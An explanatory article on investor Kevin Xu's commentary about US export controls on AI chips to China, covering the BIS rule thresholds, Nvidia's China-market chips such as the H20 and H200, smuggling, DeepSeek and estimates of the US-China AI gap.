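# Kevin Xu on US Semiconductor Export Controls against China

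## Kevin Xu and the US chip rules he writes about

Kevin Xu is a technology investor who writes Interconnected, a newsletter in English and Chinese about technology, business and US-China relations. He often writes about export controls, which are US rules that forbid selling listed goods or technology to certain buyers or countries without a government licence. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. An AI chip here means a processor, usually a graphics processor (GPU), that companies use to train AI models or run finished ones.

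Xu has worked in government, but not on export controls. He started out on presidential campaigns and then became a political appointee in the Commerce Department and the White House under Barack Obama, according to Interconnected's *Self Re-Introduction* (2024), his own account. The podcast host Kaiser Kuo, in *China's Response to U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), dates the Commerce job to Gary Locke's time as secretary, which ended in 2011, more than a decade before the first of the chip rules. At the White House, Xu worked in the press office, according to *DeepSeek*, a written interview with him in the newsletter ChinaTalk. His own biographical notes mention the Commerce Department but not BIS, its export-control bureau.

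After leaving government, he worked at the database startup PingCAP, invested in young companies with OSS Capital, and in 2021 joined GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company. He started the newsletter in February 2020, as he wrote in Interconnected's *Re-Introduction*. That October, in his first column for the magazine The Wire, he asked what $1.4 trillion could buy China in semiconductors. By his count, the newsletter had more than 10,000 subscribers by 2024, including at least seven national governments.

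He is now a full-time investor. His firm, Interconnected Capital, runs a fund that buys shares in what he calls the "picks and shovels" of AI, the hardware and software it runs on. In Interconnected Capital's *2025 Annual Letter*, he said he chooses investments by considering the technology first, then geopolitics as a help or a hindrance, then the company, and then the price, always in that order. He therefore trades on export policy as well as writing about it.

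Xu discloses holdings in letters to investors, but not in his posts about chips. His public lists for the end of December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 all leave out Nvidia, the company at the centre of the chip rules, but include other companies that the rules affect. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking equipment, sells to Chinese plants and loses orders when BIS tightens the limits. Interconnected Capital's *Q1 2026 Performance Update* (2026) shows that Xu held its shares at the end of March. Interconnected Capital's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026) shows that by the end of June he held both the shares and put options on them, which he uses as a hedge because they gain value when the share price falls. Intel, which makes processors for data centres, is on all three lists.

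Xu wrote three of his posts on the controls in the third quarter of 2025. The fund roughly doubled that quarter, and his two largest positions were Intel and Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing power. Xu publishes the names of his holdings but not their sizes, and some letters, such as Xu's *Q3 2025 Update* (2025), are for paying subscribers only. None of this shows that his positions shape his opinions, but a shareholder in Applied Materials has a clear interest in looser equipment rules, and someone who read only the posts would not learn of that interest.

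### Why chips became the point of control

Training a large AI model means multiplying large grids of numbers an enormous number of times. As Xu explained to his investors in the 2025 letter, GPUs do many of these multiplications at once. A leading model needs thousands of GPUs working together. These chips have to be made and shipped, while the data and code that also go into a model can cross a border in seconds.

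Very few companies can make leading AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, published in Interconnected in June 2026, Xu wrote that China's lack of good training data is a real problem, but one far easier to solve than building EUV machines at home and at scale.

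On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for the controls. Until then the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. As the best chips improved, the limit rose too, so China could buy chips that were no longer the best. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited current conditions. He said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

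In practice, the new doctrine removed the reason to raise the limits as technology advances. A fixed limit becomes stricter over time because each new generation of chips leaves the permitted ones further behind.

### The three rounds of rules

BIS issued the October 2022 rules on 7 October, three weeks after the speech. They required a licence for chips that met both a computing power threshold and a bandwidth threshold. A chip met the first if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length puts their speeds on one scale. A chip met the second if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Bandwidth seemed a sensible way to single out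 chips for training, since the thousands of processors in a training run must constantly swap results. Nvidia's A100, then widely used in AI data centres, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second.

The same rules went after China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS required licences for US equipment bound for any Chinese plant that made

- logic chips with raised, non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better;
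- NAND flash memory (the kind that stores files) with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM (working memory) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the circuits sit, of 18 nanometres or less.

BIS also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting production at those plants, even when the goods involved had no American content. Under foreign direct product rules, it claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology. Without these rules, the controls would have missed their main target, Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

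The bandwidth test lasted a year. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so a designer could keep the computing power, slow the links and sell the chip without a licence. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, and BIS concluded that such chips were still good enough to train large models. On 17 October 2023, BIS issued rules that replaced the bandwidth test with two other measures.

The first is total processing performance (TPP), which keeps the idea of the 2022 computing test and pins down the arithmetic:

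TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them. The A100 can perform 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

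The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only silicon made with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the power of a forbidden one. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0.

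The thresholds combine the two:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notice to BIS, which may then demand a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notice to BIS, which may then demand a licence |

Only the first row applies to chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. These are mostly gaming cards, and BIS let their sellers use the notice procedure too. The October 2023 rules also covered more equipment and more countries, and they applied to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China.

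Officials had described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning that it would guard a few technologies tightly. By August 2024, Kuo said that the yard had grown along with the fence, and he cited a report that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might be restricted next. HBM is fast memory, stacked in layers and placed beside an AI chip. Without it, a powerful processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

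The rules issued on 2 December 2024 restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS set the limit at a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack, and noted that every HBM product then in production exceeded it. The limit applies to memory sold separately; if HBM is already packaged with a processor, the thresholds for the processor apply instead. The rules therefore targeted Chinese companies that could design an AI chip and have it made but still had to buy the memory, chiefly from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea. At the same time, BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, its list of named buyers that suppliers need a licence to sell to.

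Since January 2025 the Trump administration has kept this structure and bargained over parts of it. It withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden measure on chip sales worldwide, and let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025). In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case licensing for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explained in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). More powerful chips remained restricted, and in September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, was still tracing how restricted Nvidia chips reached China.

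### What Xu has published on the controls

Xu has never set out his view of the rules in a single publicly available text. The two posts whose titles come closest to the subject, from October 2023 and July 2025, are only available to subscribers, so his position has to be gathered from interviews and public posts about other events. The main ones are listed below by date.

- 20 October 2023: Xu's *Second Order Effects of the Expanded US AI Chips Ban* (2023) came out three days after the October 2023 rules. Subscribers only.
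- 2 August 2024: Kuo recorded an episode of his Sinica podcast with Xu and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy. In the open part of the transcript Xu discusses how a Communist Party document treats generative AI; the paywall begins before he reaches chips. Kuo had asked him to act as a near co-host and question Triolo.
- 9 December 2024: Frazier, Xu and Patja's *Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race* (2024), an interview on the Lawfare podcast, followed the December 2024 rules by a week and took up their likely effect on Chinese AI.
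- 17 December 2024: *Why is China Investigating Nvidia: Blackwell*. Subscribers only.
- Early 2025: ChinaTalk interviewed him in writing about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, including what its success should mean for export controls.
- 15 April 2025: Interconnected's *NVIDIA: Made in America (by Taiwan)* is open in full. It deals mainly with Nvidia's plans for American factories, with an update on the new licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China.
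- 22 April 2025: *Huawei's Global AI Ambition: The Core Depends on The Soul*. Subscribers only.
- 10 June 2025: Xu talked for 52 minutes on the podcast The Negotiation, in an episode titled *AI, Chips, and Cloud*.
- 23 July 2025: Interconnected's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* is open in full. Two of the five things are export-control proposals, one to track the location of chips and one to restrict the parts of chipmaking machines.
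- 29 July 2025: Xu's *H20 and the Broken Export Control Debate* (2025) has the subtitle "Guess what, Chinese tech companies hate Huawei too!" Subscribers only.
- 25 August 2025: Interconnected's *The Real DeepSeek Moment Just Arrived*, open in full, is his longest free discussion of Chinese chipmaking under the controls.
- Mid-May 2026: Interconnected's *Watching the Super Bowl of US-China Nerds*, open in full, has a short passage on the H200. Xu wrote it within hours of Donald Trump's departure from Beijing, and drew on his own work preparing Obama's 2016 visit to Hangzhou.

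The May post is the closest he came in 2026 to writing a piece on the chip rules. His other posts that year, as listed on the front page of Interconnected, cover subjects such as open-source models, data centres, the movement of AI talent between countries and US action against AI models themselves. His 2026 investor letters discuss chips mostly as investments. In February, for example, he argued that AI agents would shift demand from GPUs towards ordinary processors.

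## Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

Nvidia has designed several chips to fall just under the US limits for China, and each was strong in whatever BIS did not restrict at the time. To get under the bandwidth limit in the October 2022 rules, Nvidia slowed the A100's links to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, without reducing its computing power, and sold it in China as the A800. It made the H800 the same way, slowing the newer H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links mainly hurt training, though skilled programmers can recover some of the lost time. According to the Institute for Progress, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it.

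The October 2023 rules dropped the link test and restricted both chips because of their computing power. For its next China chip, the H20, released in early 2024, Nvidia cut computing power instead of link speed. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's computing power, but the same fast links and even faster memory. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast recorded in August 2025, that Nvidia fitted the best memory it could get because BIS did not limit memory bandwidth.

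| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

### How the H20 fits under the limits

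Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That rating already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 8-bit rating gives the same TPP, because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

The density calculation usually uses a die area of 814 square millimetres. This is the size of the H100's die, which Nvidia also uses for the H20 with much of the circuitry switched off. Switching circuits off lowers the computing power but not the area, so the density also falls, to 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

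The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 at which the October 2023 rules would require notice to BIS. Below that TPP, the chip would still need notice if its density reached 3.2, but its density is about 9% lower. It would reach 3.2 only if the die were smaller than 740 square millimetres, so the exact die size hardly matters here. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence or notice. The H100's TPP and density are both more than three times the main licence thresholds.

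Other estimates agree with the figure of 148 trillion. Heim said the H100 had seven times the computing power of the H20, and Nvidia's ratings give a ratio of 6.7. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one data centre would count as a supercomputer under US rules, which set the threshold at 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is 74 trillion per chip, half the 16-bit rate, as expected from Nvidia's designs.

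The weakness matters much less in inference, the work of running a finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) takes up 70 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. This takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond, so the processor is idle most of the time. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds because its memory is slower.

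This matches the Institute for Progress's claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, but the advantage depends on how many requests the chip is serving at once. One pass through memory can serve many requests, but each request adds more arithmetic. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous requests. Long conversations need extra memory traffic, which helps the H20. Training processes huge batches of text at once, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck, so a company would need almost seven H20s to match one H100.

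Heim argued that this division between training and inference had become less useful as a basis for policy. Newer models "think" by producing many tokens before they answer, and developers use one model's output to train the next, and the H20 is well suited to both tasks. He also pointed out that Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, had memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, and that since December 2024 Huawei could no longer legally buy the HBM that goes into it. Chinese customers could still buy six stacks of HBM inside each H20.

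### The H20 in 2025

The Institute for Progress reported that by April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, and estimated that roughly a million were already in China. Press reports then suggested that the White House had dropped plans to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

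Xu accepted that reading. In Interconnected on 15 April, he cited the reports and Nvidia's new plans to manufacture in Texas and Arizona as signs that the company was "becoming quite proficient in the DC lobbying game". Shortly after he published, news came that the Commerce Department would require a licence for the H20 indefinitely. Xu left the sentence in place and added an update saying that the requirement effectively banned the chip and that Nvidia's lobbying muscle "still has a ways to go". Nvidia disclosed that officials had first told it about the requirement on 9 April, so the reports Xu relied on were already out of date.

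BIS imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular product and takes effect without a new regulation. The stated concern was that H20s could end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use, and the final figure was $4.5 billion. Chinese media most often predicted that the move would speed up domestic chip development and send customers to Huawei, according to Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements for NVIDIA H20 Chips* (2025). A few reports said Chinese companies still depended on foreign chips.

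In mid-July Washington reversed course and promised licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision was part of a bargain in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said, as quoted in Consensus Drift's *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?*. Xu had used similar language in December 2024 in the subtitle of a post on China's investigation of Nvidia, listed in his *Cloud Industry* archive: "And another chip on the negotiation table of a grand bargain".

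In August, Trump made Nvidia's H20 sales to China conditional on a share of the revenue. By his account in the ChinaTalk recording, he asked Huang for 20% and settled for 15%. He called the H20 obsolete and said that Huawei had a similar chip. Heim disagreed, citing the H20's memory and Huawei's limited production. Lutnick had put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while forecasts for H20 sales ran as high as a million.

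By then Beijing had begun to resist. Remarks by Lutnick and other US officials were circulating on Chinese social media, and Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* summed them up as an admission that Washington was allowing the H20 because it was a downgraded product and would hold Huawei back. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied existed. In August, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Xu wrote in Interconnected on 25 August that a possible Chinese ban had improved the prospects of Chinese chip companies. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, a tiny fraction of the orders it had held in April.

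### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 is a standard Nvidia chip, an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia had designed earlier chips for China to meet US export limits, but this time Washington changed the limit to allow an existing chip.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reported that the H200 had more than six times the processing power of the H20 and was far better for training than any other chip then available in China. The H200 also uses a type of memory that US companies may not export to China on its own. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) reported that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

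In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case licensing for the H200 while Congress showed more interest in limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips through cloud services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted.

Beijing soon proved to be the main obstacle. In early January the Chinese government told some companies to stop ordering H200s, according to Chip Briefing's *Daily* (2026), a semiconductor newsletter. Washington meanwhile approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Yet on 14 July Kessler told Congress that exports had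 so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

More chips arrived in August, when China began to grant import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each was understood to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported at the end of that month that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

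The forecast was too low. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. She also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had announced no change by early December.

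Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Most of the stored chips cannot be part of the $2.4 billion, because that sum spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, about a third of the price of the much weaker H20 in April 2025 orders.

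The week before Kress's announcement, the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced US chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules could have influenced Nvidia, but the Chinese import limits came first and would have held sales down anyway.

### The argument over selling

Two weeks after the July 2025 reversal, Xu called the export control debate "broken" in the title of his post on the H20. It is unclear from the title whether he wanted Washington to allow sales of the chip.

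The Institute for Progress wanted the sales stopped. It argued that inference had become central to building advanced models, so the rules should cover chips that are good at it. It also thought the orders probably broke existing law. BIS forbids exporting such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers, and the three buyers could have complied only by spreading their 1.3 million H20s over almost 500 separate data centres. Finally, it argued that Nvidia was selling every chip it could get made, so each H20 would use factory capacity that could have gone to an American customer. This argument is good for future production but weaker for the finished H20s that Nvidia had to write off.

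Nvidia argues that Chinese companies will build on whatever chips they can buy. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese companies dependent on American software. That software is chiefly CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. According to ECIPE's *NVIDIA in Chinese Market*, more than four million developers use it, which makes switching expensive. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported Huang as saying that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, objected that Nvidia had never published the numbers behind those shares, and that a larger share of a shrunken market did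 not necessarily mean Huawei could meet the demand.

Some people outside Nvidia also favour sales. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht acknowledged that most reasonable observers seemed to oppose them, but thought critics were too quick to attribute the policy to Nvidia's influence.

The argument that chip sales will keep China dependent assumes that Beijing will cooperate. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* described a return to the "sliding scale" as an admission that the stricter policy had failed and an attempt to deepen Chinese dependence through sales. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, Chinese commentators say their government sees the H200 as a way to profit from old technology and restore that dependence. Chip Briefing had doubted from the start that Beijing would let Nvidia back in fully, because doing so would conflict with China's drive for self-sufficiency.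 The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are strong evidence for that view, and they weaken the fear that Washington's permission alone would flood China with American chips.

In early 2025, Xu told ChinaTalk that if the controls loosened, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms would "immediately seek to acquire" Nvidia's products. He also said that even with $100 billion, DeepSeek would have trouble building AI infrastructure, partly because of the controls. Supporters of the controls can cite both statements, since they imply that the controls hurt Chinese firms. His August comment is more useful to Nvidia, because if a ban on the H20 helps Chinese chipmakers, then selling it should hold them back. He did not say in any of these remarks whether Washington should license the H20.

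Xu subtitled his July post "Guess what, Chinese tech companies hate Huawei too!" Only subscribers can read his argument for this, but other evidence suggests that at least some of the Chinese companies that buy AI chips prefer Nvidia's. A commentator in Asia Times said that Alibaba favoured the H20 for its existing AI systems because CUDA was more advanced than Huawei's software. The commentator expected Huawei's chips to go to state-owned enterprises instead. Huawei also competes with Alibaba and Tencent in cloud computing, so buying its chips means paying a rival. Heim thought the big companies were buying Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's because they could not tell when Washington would cut them off. Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted the H200 in 2026, but by then they needed Beijing's permission too.

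## How well Xu thinks the controls work

Xu gave his clearest verdict on 2 December 2024, the day BIS issued new rules. In the Lawfare interview that Frazier and colleagues published a week later, he called the controls "efficacious enough" to keep China "reasonably behind". He estimated that Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by a year to a year and a half. He had only begun to read the new rules, so he was mostly judging the two earlier rounds of controls.

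By this standard, the controls work if the United States keeps a lead, even a "sometimes uncomfortable" one. Xu did not think the aim had ever been to make China "lie down flat and give up". Others in Washington used a similar standard. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded in March 2025 that controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. FDD (2025), a think tank that supports the controls, wrote that they were meant to slow and shrink China's progress, not erase it.

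The official aim was more ambitious. Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead in technologies such as chips, while Xu measured the lead in finished AI models. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reported that the gap in chips had grown while the gap in models had shrunk. That would be progress by Sullivan's measure but a setback by Xu's. Xu also did not define "reasonably", saying only that people might measure the lead in time or in model versions. This standard is so loose that the controls would have to fail badly to prove him wrong.

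Xu's own estimates of the US lead varied. Two weeks before the Lawfare recording, he put it at one to two years in Interconnected's *What Does Hitting Scaling Law Limit Mean for US-China AI Competition*. On Lawfare he mentioned that DeepSeek and Alibaba had just come close to matching o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the gaps between AI developers were perhaps six to nine months. He was talking about labs in general, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lag of 18 months.

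Even so, he said in the ChinaTalk interview that the controls had "worked reasonably well", because Chinese labs would have gone much further without them. This is a different kind of claim, since he is comparing China's progress with what it would have been under other rules.

### What the verdict depends on

In reaching his verdict, Xu assumes that AI models will keep improving as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power, a pattern researchers call the scaling law. He stressed that this law is only an observation, which the industry follows until it stops being true.

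In November 2024, press reports suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were getting smaller gains from larger training runs. Xu reasoned that the best GPUs help most in pre-training, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of data. If extra computing power brought smaller gains there, China would lose less by going without those GPUs, and the controls would weaken at about the same pace. But he thought scaling was unlikely to hit a limit soon.

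He was more confident about a second threat to the controls, which is that models like o1 move demand from training to inference. "This trend favors China," he wrote in Interconnected, because the most powerful training chips would matter less. But that helps China only if it has enough chips for inference, and Washington restricted HBM sold on its own in December 2024 and the H20 for part of 2025. Reasoning models may have changed which chips the controls need to cover without making the controls less useful.

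Xu also thought the controls' success depended on other governments. China buys chipmaking equipment from American companies, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. If the Japanese and Dutch companies keep selling machines that American companies are barred from selling, Chinese factories lose little. Xu said that controls by the United States alone would not really matter, and he thought the alliance behind them was "falling apart a little bit". Early reports suggested that Japan and the Netherlands would not fully match the new rules.

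Xu could see why allies might hold back from cooperating with the controls. China is a huge market, and a company that has spent five years developing a machine does not want to be barred from selling it to a quarter of its customers. Tokyo Electron and ASML are also among the most important companies in their countries, so their governments listen to them. Washington had found it harder to explain how the controls protected Japan or Europe than how they protected the United States. Xu also expected allies to save their cooperation to bargain with in tariff negotiations with Trump.

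Xu did not return to this worry in his July 2025 Interconnected review of the White House's AI Action Plan. He wrote that rules already kept almost all advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, and he called the plan's proposal to restrict parts for that equipment as well an aggressive extension of the controls. A rule on parts would face the same difficulty, because it would do little unless suppliers outside the United States also followed it.

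The last uncertainty is how many advanced chips China can make for itself. By the end of 2024 Chinese factories were producing 7-nanometre chips, which many people had assumed the earlier rules would prevent. They used older lithography machines, which cannot print such a fine pattern in one exposure. A factory can split the pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another on the same layer. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer chips and more of them are faulty.

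Poor yield, meaning a low share of working chips, is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. Suppose defects fall at random and 60% of chips measuring one square centimetre work. A chip six times as large has to avoid defects in six such areas, so only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, would work. In practice, manufacturers do better by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest of the chip. Still, a factory that can make 7-nanometre phone chips may be far from making AI chips in bulk.

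Xu's question, then, was how many chips China could make in the time it had. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described China's domestic supply as high in defects, divided among many developers and insufficient for training at the largest scale. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, but that alone does not mean it trained the model on them. In August, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* still treated it as an open question how close China was to training leading models entirely on its own hardware.

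### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also obtain American chips that they cannot legally import. In his July 2025 post, Xu called the argument over smuggling one of the most frustrating policy debates of recent years. Some good reports showed smuggling was happening, but Nvidia denied it outright, and people who claimed to know its scale "won't show their work". He welcomed the Action Plan's proposal for location verification, which would let sellers or officials check where a chip is. He thought it would at least replace some of the guesswork with evidence.

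More evidence is now available, though it is still incomplete. Epoch AI thought it likely that smugglers had brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia GPUs into China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI servers to China, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology. On the rough assumption that the servers cost $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, that sum would cover 50,000 to 83,000 chips. This one alleged scheme would then be about as large as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling up to 2025.

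Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not make them useless. An analyst named Sanders argued in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that the controls still make AI development much more expensive for China. The Action Plan only recommended location verification, and C4ADS was still tracing smuggled chips more than a year later.

Xu noticed that location verification would do nothing about rented chips. A company could legally install a large cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, for example, and rent it to customers whose work the US government might object to. Every chip would pass a location check because it would be where it was supposed to be. Xu saw no restriction on cloud services in the Action Plan.

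The US government has since tried to close this gap. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, BIS extended its licence requirement on 31 May 2026 to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is based. It is unclear how much this added, because the October 2023 rules already covered foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The change also dealt with buying chips, while Xu's example was about renting them. The administration did not issue rules on remote access until November 2026, about 16 months after his post, and it is too early to judge them.

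### DeepSeek as evidence

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. The following week it set off a sharp fall in technology shares, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Xu told ChinaTalk that they were confusing tactics with strategy. In his view, "small yard, high fence" was the strategy, which explained why the United States had controls, and the controls were a tactic that was working. The distinction is not entirely convincing, because "small yard, high fence" also describes a method and leaves the purpose of the fence unstated.

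Xu argued more convincingly that DeepSeek was too unusual to support general conclusions about Chinese AI. A quantitative hedge fund paid for the lab, so the lab didn't need to earn money from its models. The fund had run its own data centre since about 2019, before the chip controls began. Trading funds make money by getting the most speed out of their hardware, and DeepSeek's engineers brought that skill to AI. They wrote some instructions for Nvidia's chips at a level below CUDA.

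Xu also said the training costs people quoted for DeepSeek were "obviously cherry-picked". DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million H800 hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. That figure leaves out the experiments before the final run.

Many people attribute DeepSeek's efficiency to scarcity. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that DeepSeek's engineers worked on efficient training because they could not get unlimited computing power. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) said that Chinese labs in general had to improve the design of their models because they could not buy the best GPUs.

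Supporters of the controls point to the chips DeepSeek had. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It said the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month of issuing the October 2022 rules but took almost another year to correct it. FDD said instead that DeepSeek's main models relied on A100-era chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad. In either case, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of how well the later rules work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint.

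These two readings are compatible. If, as Xu says, DeepSeek's engineers learned to save computing power at a trading fund, scarcity cannot explain all of their efficiency, but it probably explains some of it. Xu listed careful management of traffic between chips among DeepSeek's achievements, and slower links between chips were what set the H800 apart from the H100.

By August 2025, Xu was writing in Interconnected that the DeepSeek shock of that January was "more of a headfake". He thought the real DeepSeek moment might be the company's brief comment about a number format. That comment had just sent Chinese chip shares up.

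### The lead in 2026

Xu's verdict can be checked against a prediction he made in the title of a subscriber-only post, *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (2024). In a free post that November, he gave the reason he expected this, which was that Nvidia would be selling Blackwell chips in volume everywhere except China.

Early in 2026 there was little sign of a wide gap. The subtitle of Xu's *The AI Competition as a Football Game* (2026) gave the half-time score as "USA 29 - China 25". In March the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) described the American lead in model capabilities as narrow. But by 30 November, Gavekal Technologies' *Chips* reported that Chinese developers had accepted that they were falling farther behind the leading American labs. This fits Xu's prediction, although it came late in the year. None of these sources measures the gap in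 months, so they cannot show whether his estimate of a year to a year and a half still holds.

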